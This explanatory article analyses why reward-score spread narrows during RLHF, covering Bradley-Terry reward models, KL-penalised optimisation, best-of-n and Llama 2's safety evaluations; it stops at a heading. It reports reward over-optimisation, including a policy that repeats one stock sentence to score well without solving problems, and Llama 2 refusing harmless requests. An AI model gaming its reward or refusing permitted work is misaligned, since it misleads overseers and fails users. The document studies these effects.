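# Falling reward variance after reinforcement learning from human feedback: better behaviour or over-optimisation of the reward model?

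## What does it mean to say that reward variance has collapsed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. As this training goes on, the average score often rises while the spread of scores shrinks. Engineers then say that the reward variance has collapsed, but the phrase can refer to several different spreads, some of which have little to do with the answers.

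### From comparisons to a trained policy

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model.

A preference pair records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on several language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

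The usual way from orders to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two hidden scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that about 73% of comparisons favour the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers adjust its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

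$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

In the reinforcement-learning step the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model as it stood before this step. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

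The first term is the mean reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two policies match and large when the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The objective has no term for the spread of rewards, so any narrowing is a by-product of optimising for a higher mean.

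The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes. Its score is a proxy reward, which training maximises. The true reward is the quality that people want, which nobody can compute directly, so experimenters often use a gold reward instead, which is the score from a stronger evaluator. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stays flat or falls. One cause is exploitation, in which the policy gets high scores from the reward model's errors, without the quality to match. Lambert thinks RLHF can never fully solve over-optimisation, because a learned score is always an approximation.

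### Variance within a prompt and variance across prompts

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give reward variance a formal definition. Fix one prompt $x$ and one policy $\pi$, and let $\bar r(x)$ be the mean score of the policy's answers to that prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

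"Reward variance" without further qualification means this quantity. An equivalent form is easier to picture. Draw two answers $y$ and $y'$ independently from the policy and square the difference between their scores. Because the draws are independent, the cross term in the expansion is the product of two equal means:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-r')^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,\bar r^{\,2} + \mathbb{E}[r'^2] = 2\big(\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\bar r^{\,2}\big) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}[r]$$

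Reward variance is half the mean squared difference between the scores of two answers sampled independently from the policy. It measures how much the reward model's scores differ across the answers the policy tends to give. If scores are bounded, an answer that the policy almost never gives adds almost nothing to the variance, so the same frozen reward model can produce a high variance for one policy and a low one for another.

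Reward variance can fall for two reasons. The policy may concentrate on fewer distinct answers, or it may still give varied answers that the reward model scores alike. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls the loss of variety "distribution collapse" and lists perplexity, entropy and the frequency of repetitions as ways to measure it. A policy that always gives the same text must have zero reward variance, but a policy with zero reward variance can still give varied text, since a thousand differently worded answers can all score 3.

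Training plots often show something cruder. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a study of small language models in training on mathematics problems, plots the standard deviation of rewards within each batch, which fell from about 1.8 to about 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. A batch ordinarily holds answers to many prompts. If it does, its variance has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[r]}_{\text{pooled}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\bar r(x)\big]}_{\text{between prompts}}$$

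The within-prompt part is the average of the reward variances defined above. The between-prompt part is the variance of the prompts' mean scores. An example with two prompts and two answers each can show how much the parts can differ. In this example, the listed scores are the whole distribution, so each variance is calculated by dividing by the number of scores.

| | Before training | After training |
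|---|---|---|
| Scores on prompt A | 1, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Scores on prompt B | 5, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Mean of all four scores | 4 | 5 |
| Within-prompt variance | 1 | 0 |
| Between-prompt variance | 4 | 4 |
| Pooled variance | 5 | 4 |

For each prompt, the reward model now gives all the policy's answers the same score, but a histogram of these scores pooled across prompts narrows by only a fifth.

It is just as easy to mistake a fall in pooled variance for a fall within prompts. Suppose training had instead raised prompt A to the level of prompt B, so that both scored (5, 7). Pooled variance would have dropped from 5 to 1 only because the gap between the prompts closed, while within-prompt variance stayed at 1. Without separate figures for variance within and between prompts, we can't tell whether the fall on GSM8K was of one kind, the other or a mixture.

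### Traps of scale

Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so doubling all scores quadruples the variance without changing any ranking. Comparing the variances of two reward models therefore requires putting them on a common scale, as Razin and colleagues do by normalising the rewards in their experiments.

Scale still has some meaning, because under Bradley-Terry a wider gap represents a more confident preference. But it also depends on how the developers made the labels. Gao and colleagues always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference. They then had to rescale their proxies, because these labels leave out the gold model's confidence. Scale also affects training, since multiplying $r$ by $c$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. It is less of a problem within one run, because if the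 reward model stays frozen, the ratio of the variance after training to the variance before it is the same for every $c$.

The other trap is comparing the level of scores across prompts. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding any number $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone to $r(x,y)$ leaves the loss unchanged. In statistical terms, pairwise data can identify only reward differences, as Liu and colleagues note. We therefore can't tell from the preference data whether a score of 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another.

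In the worked example, if we add 96 to every score on prompt B, the pooled variance falls from 2,501 to 2,500 after training, whereas if we instead subtract 4 from the original scores, it falls from 1 to 0. Both reward models imply the same preference probabilities within each prompt, and both show within-prompt variance falling from 1 to 0. Either shift changes the policy's objective only by a constant, because every answer to a prompt receives the same $b(x)$.

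In practice one network scores all prompts, so the constant it adds to each prompt's scores is unlikely to be random and may well track something such as the prompt's difficulty. But no comparison in the training data constrains these constants, so the spread of scores between prompts may mean nothing. Gao and colleagues recentre each reward model so that the initial policy's mean score is zero, which fixes the overall level but leaves the per-prompt constants in place. Removing them requires subtracting a separate value for each prompt, such as the reference policy's mean score on that prompt.

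### Quantities with similar names

In much of the reinforcement-learning literature, "variance" refers to noise in gradient estimates. The training algorithm estimates the direction of each update from a limited sample of answers, so the estimate varies with the sample. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) credits the advantage estimates in PPO, GRPO and RLOO, three common training algorithms, with lowering that noise. An advantage is the amount by which an answer's score exceeds a baseline. Subtracting the same baseline from all scores on a prompt can make the updates steadier, but it doesn't change the reward variance. Less gradient noise is generally desirable, but low reward variance may not be.

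Reward variance also differs from disagreement among reward models. Developers sometimes train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how widely their scores for one answer differ. For example, three models might score an answer at 2, 5 and 8, and each might give every other answer to that prompt the same score it gave the first. Reward variance is then zero under all three models, although their disagreement looks large. Some of that disagreement may be meaningless, because each model's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant.

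The third source of confusion is the phrase "reward collapse". Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, use it for a fault in the reward model, one that can be present before any policy has trained against it. In their setting people rank $n$ answers to each prompt, and the reward model gives scores between 0 and 1 that push higher-ranked answers above lower-ranked ones. If the network is flexible enough to fit every prompt perfectly, then each prompt poses the same problem:

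$$\max_{0\le r_n\le\dots\le r_1\le 1}\ \sum_{i<j} U(r_i - r_j)$$

where $r_1$ is the score of the top-ranked answer and $U$ is a fixed increasing function; $U = \log\sigma$ gives the Bradley-Terry loss. The prompt appears nowhere in this expression. Every prompt therefore ends up with the same ladder of scores, apart from a possible shift of the whole ladder. That is a poor fit to the variety of questions people ask. Answers to "what is the capital of New Zealand" ought to fall into a high cluster and a low one, and stories about a best friend ought to cover a continuous range.

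The distribution of scores depends on $U$ and need not be narrow. With $U(z)=z$, half the scores are 0 and half are 1, which gives a variance of 0.25, the largest possible on that scale. With $U(z)=-1/z$, the scores are evenly spaced and the variance approaches 0.083 as the number of answers grows. For $\log\sigma$, a theorem in the paper implies that with many answers, at least 35% of the scores cluster at each end of the scale. Reward collapse in this sense can therefore occur even when reward variance is at its maximum.

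Song and colleagues observed the effect when they trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open language model, as a reward model on 128 prompts with five ranked answers each. They also built an artificial case in which longer answers counted as better. Some questions had answers with evenly spread lengths, and others had answers clustered around 30 or 60 words. A fixed $U$ produced very similar score distributions for the two kinds of question, including on held-out questions. Choosing $U$ to suit the kind of question separated the distributions.

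The language-model run made ten passes over its few prompts, whereas Lambert reports that a single pass is most common, to avoid overfitting. The result is best read as a limit that long training on a fixed ranking loss approaches. The closer a reward model is to that limit, the less we can learn about two prompts from the difference in their variance.

Researchers still use "reward collapse" in different ways. For example, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) applies it to reasoning models whose answers shrink below a length threshold while their accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for at least 200 training steps.

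### One histogram, two explanations

Reward variance within prompts, measured on a fixed scale, can fall even when the answers are wrong. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* interprets its narrowing scores on GSM8K as healthy convergence on correct solutions. But in work on agents that operate mobile-phone interfaces, *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) points out that the spread within a group of attempts vanishes both when all succeed and when all fail. In that setting, the mean distinguishes the two cases because the reward itself records success or failure.

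A learned reward model offers no such check, since its mean is also a proxy. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a policy trained against a model built to penalise wrong steps in mathematical reasoning. The policy ended up producing the same sentence every time, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no wrong step but solves nothing. A narrow band of high scores can come from uniformly good answers or from answers that share a flaw the reward model scores highly, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

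## How much does optimisation narrow the scores by itself?

A narrow band of scores is only informative if it is narrower than optimisation alone would make it. For the KL-penalised objective, we can calculate how wide that band would be, because the optimal policy has a closed form. Its scores may be more or less spread out than the reference policy's, depending on the shape of the score distribution before training. Some shapes become narrower, one keeps its width, and others become wider.

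### The optimum is a reweighted reference policy

Fix one prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation and write $s = 1/\beta$, so that a weaker penalty means a larger $s$. The exponential tilt of the reference policy is

$$\pi_s(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{s\,r(y)}$$

If one answer scores one point more than another, optimisation multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^s$, which is about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

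Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short proof that no policy does better. Solve the definition for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_s(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \log Z(s)\big]$$

Then substitute this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$. The terms in $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_s)$$

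The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_s$, so the tilt is the only optimum. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) replace the penalty with a hard limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy and get the same family of policies, with one value of $s$ for each limit.

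### Reward variance is the rate at which the mean rises

Let $m(s)$ be the mean score under $\pi_s$ and $V(s)$ the reward variance. To see how they change with $s$, differentiate the logarithm of the tilt:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log \pi_s(y) = r(y) - \frac{Z'(s)}{Z(s)} = r(y) - m(s)$$

The last step holds because $Z'(s)/Z(s) = \sum_y \pi_s(y)\,r(y)$. Answers above the current mean gain probability and answers below it lose probability, each in proportion to its distance from the mean. The mean therefore changes at the rate

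$$\frac{dm}{ds} = \sum_y r(y)\,\pi_s(y)\,\big(r(y)-m(s)\big) = V(s)$$

The variance is the mean of $(r-m)^2$, and $s$ affects it both through the probabilities and through $m$:

$$\frac{dV}{ds} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}\big[(r-m)^3\big] - 2\,\frac{dm}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r-m] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}\big[(r-m)^3\big]$$

The second term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. This leaves the third central moment, which is positive when the longer tail is on the right and negative when it is on the left.

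The scores narrow when they have a long left tail, because the tilt mostly removes bad answers. If the long tail is on the right, the scores spread out, because the tilt promotes rare high-scoring answers while many ordinary ones remain. The mean rises in both cases, since a variance can't be negative.

The successive derivatives of $\log Z(s)$ are the cumulants of the score distribution: the mean, the variance, the third central moment, and then more complicated measures of shape. Yang and colleagues relate the reward's cumulants under the aligned policy to the Rényi cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions.

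The same calculation shows how much divergence from the reference policy each gain in mean reward requires. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $s\,m(s) - \log Z(s)$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $s\,V(s)$. Mean reward therefore rises by $1/s$ per unit of added divergence, whatever the distribution.

### Four score distributions

**A Gaussian shifts without narrowing.** Suppose the reference policy's scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying its density by $e^{sr}$ and completing the square gives another normal density, with mean $\mu + s\sigma^2$ and the same variance. With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $s = 2$, the mean rises to 2 and the variance stays at 1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the underlying fact that all cumulants of a Gaussian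 beyond the second are zero. In that paper the distribution describes uncertainty about the score of a single answer, but the algebra is the same.

The variance can fall even if the scores start out symmetric. Scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have no skew at first, so their variance of 0.083 barely changes initially. But the tilt soon skews the distribution, and by $s = 3$ the variance has fallen to 0.056.

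The Gaussian case also explains a pattern in training curves. Its KL divergence is $s^2\sigma^2/2$, so the mean gains exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that no policy can gain more than this when the reference scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* mentions a finding that mean reward rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ throughout RLHF training, but doesn't explain it. A tilt with constant variance would produce a straight line when mean reward is plotted against $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. If the variance fell as $s$ grew, the curve would bend below that line.

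**A pass/fail reward narrows once most answers pass.** This is the usual reward for mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the main case in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025). If the reference policy passes with probability $p_0$, the tilt multiplies the odds of passing by $e^s$:

$$p(s) = \frac{p_0\,e^s}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^s}, \qquad V(s) = p(s)\,\big(1-p(s)\big)$$

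For a prompt with an initial pass rate of 50%, the pass rate rises to 95% at $s = 3$ and the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.045. For a harder prompt that starts at 5%, the pass rate rises to 51% at $s = 3$ and the variance rises from 0.048 to 0.25, before falling to 0.043 at $s = 6$. The same penalty can therefore narrow the scores on the easy prompts in a mixed set while widening them on the hard ones.

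**Optimisation widens an exponential right tail.** Let the scores start at 0 and have density $e^{-r}$, so each extra point makes an answer about 2.7 times rarer. The tilt makes the density proportional to $e^{-(1-s)r}$, with mean $1/(1-s)$ and variance $1/(1-s)^2$. At $s = 0.5$, the mean has risen from 1 to 2 and the variance from 1 to 4. At $s = 1$, the weight $e^{sr}$ grows as fast as the original density falls, so $Z(s)$ is infinite and no optimum exists. With errors that have still heavier tails, this happens at any positive $s$, which matters for whether over-optimisation can occur without a fall in variance.

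If the tail is reversed, so that scores have a ceiling and thin out exponentially below it, the result also reverses. The variance is then $1/(1+s)^2$, which falls from 0.44 at $s = 0.5$ to 0.06 at $s = 3$.

**A bounded score has to narrow as its mean nears the limit.** For a score between 0 and 1, $r^2$ is never larger than $r$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[r^2] \le m$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - m^2 \le m(1-m)$$

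If scores run from 0 to 1 and average 0.98, their variance can be at most 0.0196 and their standard deviation at most 0.14. This follows from the Bhatia–Davis inequality, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses in its error bounds. The inequality doesn't depend on tilting or training, so it holds for any policy and for scores pooled across prompts. For scores from $a$ to $b$ with mean $m$, the variance is at most $(b-m)(m-a)$. A judge that marks from 1 to 10 and averages 9.8 therefore can't have a standard deviation above 1.33.

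The spread of scores reaches the limit only if every answer gets the minimum or maximum score, as with pass/fail rewards. Most scores are less polarised, so a distribution near the top of its scale is usually narrower than the limit allows.

A single distribution can also widen and then narrow. Yang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a vocabulary of three tokens, which have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 under the reference model. The reward is the logarithm of a second distribution, so the tokens score about −0.41, −2.20 and −1.50. The highest-scoring token is the rarest, which gives the scores a longer right tail. Putting these numbers into the tilt gives a score variance of 0.39 at $s = 0$, 0.44 at $s = 1$ and 0.11 at $s = 3$. In their setting, tokens are independent and rewards add up along the answer, so the total score's variance changes by the same proportions whatever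 the answer's length.

### Why best-of-n narrows a Gaussian

Best-of-n optimises against the same reward model without changing the network. It draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If one draw scores at most $r$ with probability $F(r)$, the highest score is at most $r$ with probability $F(r)^n$, because all $n$ draws must score at most $r$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this to derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns each answer.

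For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, $F(r) = r$ and the winner's density is $n r^{n-1}$. The mean is $n/(n+1)$ and the mean square is $n/(n+2)$, so

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{n}{n+2} - \frac{n^2}{(n+1)^2} = \frac{n}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

The table compares this with two other starting distributions.

| Variance of the winning score | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.0069 | 0.0001 |
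| Standard normal | 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The normal row is surprising because the tilt doesn't change a Gaussian's width. The two methods weight very high scores differently. The tilt multiplies the density by $e^{sr}$, which keeps growing with the score, while best-of-n multiplies it by $nF(r)^{n-1}$, which depends only on the answer's rank and can never exceed $n$. With ten draws from a standard normal, best-of-n gives a score of 3 only 1.2 times the weight of a score of 2, because either would almost certainly beat the other nine. A tilt that reaches the same mean, 1.54, would give it 4.7 times the weight.

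The log-density of a Gaussian is a downward parabola whose curvature sets the variance. The tilt adds a straight line, $sr$, which moves the peak without changing the curvature, so the variance stays the same. Best-of-n adds $(n-1)\log F(r)$, which rises steeply at low scores and flattens at high ones, so it increases the downward curvature and narrows the distribution.

The two methods therefore give the same distribution if and only if $\log F(r)$ is a straight line. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove that, for continuous scores without ties, the distributions coincide only if the scores have a maximum and their density falls exponentially below it. In that case best-of-n divides the variance by $n^2$, so taking the best of ten draws reduces it to a hundredth.

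Mroueh's analysis helps explain why the rows differ so much. He treats any score as an increasing function of an exponential variable, so the best of $n$ scores is the same function of the largest of $n$ exponential draws. That largest draw grows roughly like $\log n$, while its variance never exceeds 1.65. The variance of the best score therefore depends on how steep the function is near that draw. For normally distributed scores, the function flattens slowly and the variance shrinks roughly like $1/\log n$, whereas for uniformly distributed scores it flattens exponentially and the variance shrinks like $1/n^2$.

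Best-of-n can also widen scores before it narrows them. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible answers, which have probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The reward variance rises from 0.032 at $n = 1$ to 0.109 at $n = 10$, then falls to 0.031 at $n = 50$. At $n = 10$, best-of-n selects the top answer only 40% of the time, so the scores are split between 0.820 and the two much lower rewards.

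Yang and colleagues nevertheless prove that the two methods become equivalent as answers get longer, if tokens are independent, the reward is a sum over tokens, and $n$ grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a limited amount of the preceding text. But both theorems are about the KL divergence between the two policies divided by the length of the answer, so any divergence that grows more slowly than the length disappears in the limit.

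The spread of total scores is such a mismatch. In a Gaussian version of the setting, with 100 tokens that each add a variance of 1 and an allowed divergence of 0.1 per token, the tilt keeps the total variance at 100. Best-of-n at the matching $n$, about 22,000, reduces it to roughly 8. Equivalence in this sense supports conclusions about mean reward per token, but we can't use it to infer one method's variance from the other's.

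### What happens without the penalty

As $\beta$ approaches zero, $s$ grows without limit. The odds of one answer over another are proportional to $e^{s\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, so the highest-scoring answers eventually take all the probability. If several answers tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. In the limit, every answer the policy gives has the same score, so the reward variance is zero.

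This limit applies to every case above once we take into account that a real model has finitely many answers, since its vocabulary and maximum length are finite. Some answer must then have the highest score, $r_{\max}$. Because the variance is the slope of the mean, adding it up over all values of $s$ gives the total distance that the mean can travel:

$$\int_0^\infty V(s)\,ds = r_{\max} - m(0)$$

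A Gaussian or exponential tail can only approximate the distribution of scores, and the approximation fails near the top. Optimisation may at first shift the scores without changing their spread, or may widen it, but strong enough optimisation eventually narrows it.

When this happens depends on how rare the top answers are. Suppose one answer in a million scores 1 and the rest score 0. By the pass/fail formula, the variance starts at 0.000001, peaks at 0.25 when $s$ reaches 13.8, and falls to 0.002 by $s = 20$.

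*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argues that this collapse would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy could sample every possible text. The policy would still end up producing only the highest-scoring text, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring one reduces the expected reward. The paper also argues that people wouldn't want just one answer. Actual training runs do lose diversity, but judging how much of that loss is harmful requires examining the answers rather than the scores.

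### Right and wrong reward models narrow alike

The tilt, its moments and the bound for bounded scores depend only on the reference policy and the proxy reward, not the true reward. Two reward models that produce the same score distribution therefore produce the same narrowing, even if only one of them matches the true reward.

In a toy model from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the reference policy usually gives a good answer and occasionally a bad one. The true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the proxy mistakenly scores the bad ones higher. For example, the reference policy might give these unusual answers 1% of the time, and the proxy might score them 1 and the usual answer 0. A second case could have the same proxy, but with unusual answers that really are better by one point.

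| | s = 0 | s = 4.6 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unusual answers | 1% | 50% | 99.6% |
| Variance of the proxy reward | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0045 |
| Mean true reward if the proxy is wrong | −0.01 | −0.50 | −0.996 |
| Mean true reward if the proxy is right | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.996 |

The first two rows are common to both worlds, so the proxy scores give no hint of which one is real.

The derivative from earlier shows which quantity would distinguish them. If $g(y)$ is the true reward, its mean under the tilt changes at the rate

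$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[g] = \sum_y g(y)\,\pi_s(y)\,\big(r(y)-m(s)\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(g, r)$$

More optimisation raises the true reward while the true and proxy rewards have positive covariance across the policy's answers, and lowers it once the covariance is negative. In the toy model, the covariance equals plus or minus the proxy variance, depending on the world. The proxy variance limits how fast the true reward can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls.

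### How closely trained networks follow the tilt

Real training only approximates the tilt, which Dandapanthula and colleagues label a simplifying assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser of the objective, which repeatedly samples answers, scores them and updates the policy. PPO may stop well short of the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* adds that the optimum may lie outside the set of distributions the network can represent.

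*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) explains that the tilt only reweights answers that the reference policy can already give. In theory, that includes an answer with a probability of one in a billion, but an algorithm that learns from its own samples is unlikely ever to draw it. If the tilt widens the spread of scores mainly by promoting such rare answers, the widening may never appear in a real run.

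A policy can also come close to the optimum on the objective while its scores have a very different spread. The identity that proved the tilt optimal shows that any policy falls short of the optimum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_s)$. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states this result as an average over prompts. Suppose the tilt's scores are Gaussian with variance 1, and a trained policy has the same mean but only a twentieth of the variance. The divergence between them can be as small as 1.02, which at $\beta = 0.1$ puts the trained policy only about 0.1 below the optimum. Training that stops when the objective levels off could therefore leave the scores much narrower than they would be at the optimum.

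Samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate how much narrowing the tilt would produce for a given prompt. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* points out that $\beta \log Z(s)$, the optimal value of the objective, is easy to estimate from these samples. The variance can be estimated from them too, by weighting each sampled score $r_i$ by $e^{s r_i}$ and computing the weighted variance. This works for moderate $s$. At high $s$ a few top-scoring samples carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate shrinks towards zero only because the sample contains no better answers.

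## When does a narrower distribution go with better behaviour?

Optimisation can narrow the scores whether or not the answers improve. They do improve when training narrows the scores by removing the worst answers. Before reinforcement learning, a model may answer most prompts adequately but occasionally misread the question or write something harmful. If those failures score far below everything else, they account for most of the reward variance, so eliminating them removes most of the variance.

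Suppose one answer in ten scores −3 and the rest score 0. An exponential tilt with $s = 1$ leaves the typical answer unchanged but makes the policy much more reliable, cutting the share of bad answers from 10% to 0.6%. The mean rises by only 0.28, while the variance falls by 94%, from 0.81 to 0.05.

### What should happen if the low tail has gone

This explanation predicts that the lower quantiles of the scores rise most. Let $q_u$ be the score that a share $u$ of the answers falls below, $f$ the density of scores and $m_u$ the mean of the scores below $q_u$. Under the tilt, the share of answers below a fixed score shrinks at the rate $u\,(m - m_u)$. To keep a share $u$ below it, the quantile has to move up at the rate

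$$\frac{dq_u}{ds} = \frac{u\,(m - m_u)}{f(q_u)}$$

The density is in the denominator, so a quantile can move far where scores are sparse. For Gaussian scores, the two effects cancel and every quantile rises at the same rate. For scores that thin out exponentially below a ceiling, raising $s$ from 0 to 1 lifts the 5th percentile by 1.5 points, the median by 0.35 and the 95th percentile by 0.03.

That pattern concerns only the proxy reward. If behaviour has improved, an evaluator not used in training should also find fewer bad answers, and the lower quantiles of its scores should rise.

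The reward model's scores are more likely to agree with true quality at the bottom of the range than at the top. If a score equals true quality plus a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the model misranks two answers 1.7% of the time when they are three points apart in quality, but 36% of the time when they are half a point apart. Removing gross failures is therefore a safer use of the reward model than choosing among good answers. However, this argument assumes that the errors are random. If the reward model consistently scores a certain kind of bad answer highly, those answers were never in the low tail, so training won't remove them.

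### The safety scores of Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, compares two intermediate versions of the chat model, only one of which was trained on adversarial prompts during RLHF. Meta scored both with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On a safety test set, the version trained on adversarial prompts had higher safety scores and a thinner tail of scores near zero. The distribution of helpfulness scores was about the same for both versions.

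A second experiment compared six versions of the model, trained on between 0% and 100% of roughly 100,000 safety examples plus the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples. As the safety data increased, the mean safety score rose and the left tail of the distribution gradually disappeared, while mean helpfulness held steady. The report describes this as safety data for the RLHF stage, but it refers to the training recipe for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. These results may therefore show little about reinforcement learning.

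The report also explains that the tail might come from annotators, who differ in how well they write. A model that imitates their answers learns the poor ones too. Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare two answers, so a reward model trained on their comparisons soon learns to give poor answers low scores.

Meta's own reward models produced the scores in these plots, which makes them evidence about the proxy. *Llama 2* does include more independent checks:

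- A second, more general reward model, trained on open datasets, showed no divergence from the scores that Meta was optimising.
- With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest chat model still won more than 60% of comparisons with ChatGPT, though by a smaller margin than Meta's reward models gave it.
- Human raters looked for safety violations in answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts and found rates comparable to or lower than those of rival models.
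- People trying to provoke violations from the 7-billion-parameter model found 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour at first and 0.45 after several rounds of refinement.

The last figure is the closest to a human count of the low tail. But Meta used data from those exercises in further training, and it didn't refine the models through reinforcement learning alone. The human raters also judged the finished models rather than the versions in the plots. Together, the checks make it very likely that safety really improved, but they don't establish how much of the thinning of the low tail in the plots reflects that improvement.

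With more safety data, the model also refused harmless requests more often. A safety score alone wouldn't reveal this drawback, because a needless refusal is safe and can score highly. Such refusals remained rare on the ordinary helpfulness prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts chosen because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

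### When the reward checks correctness

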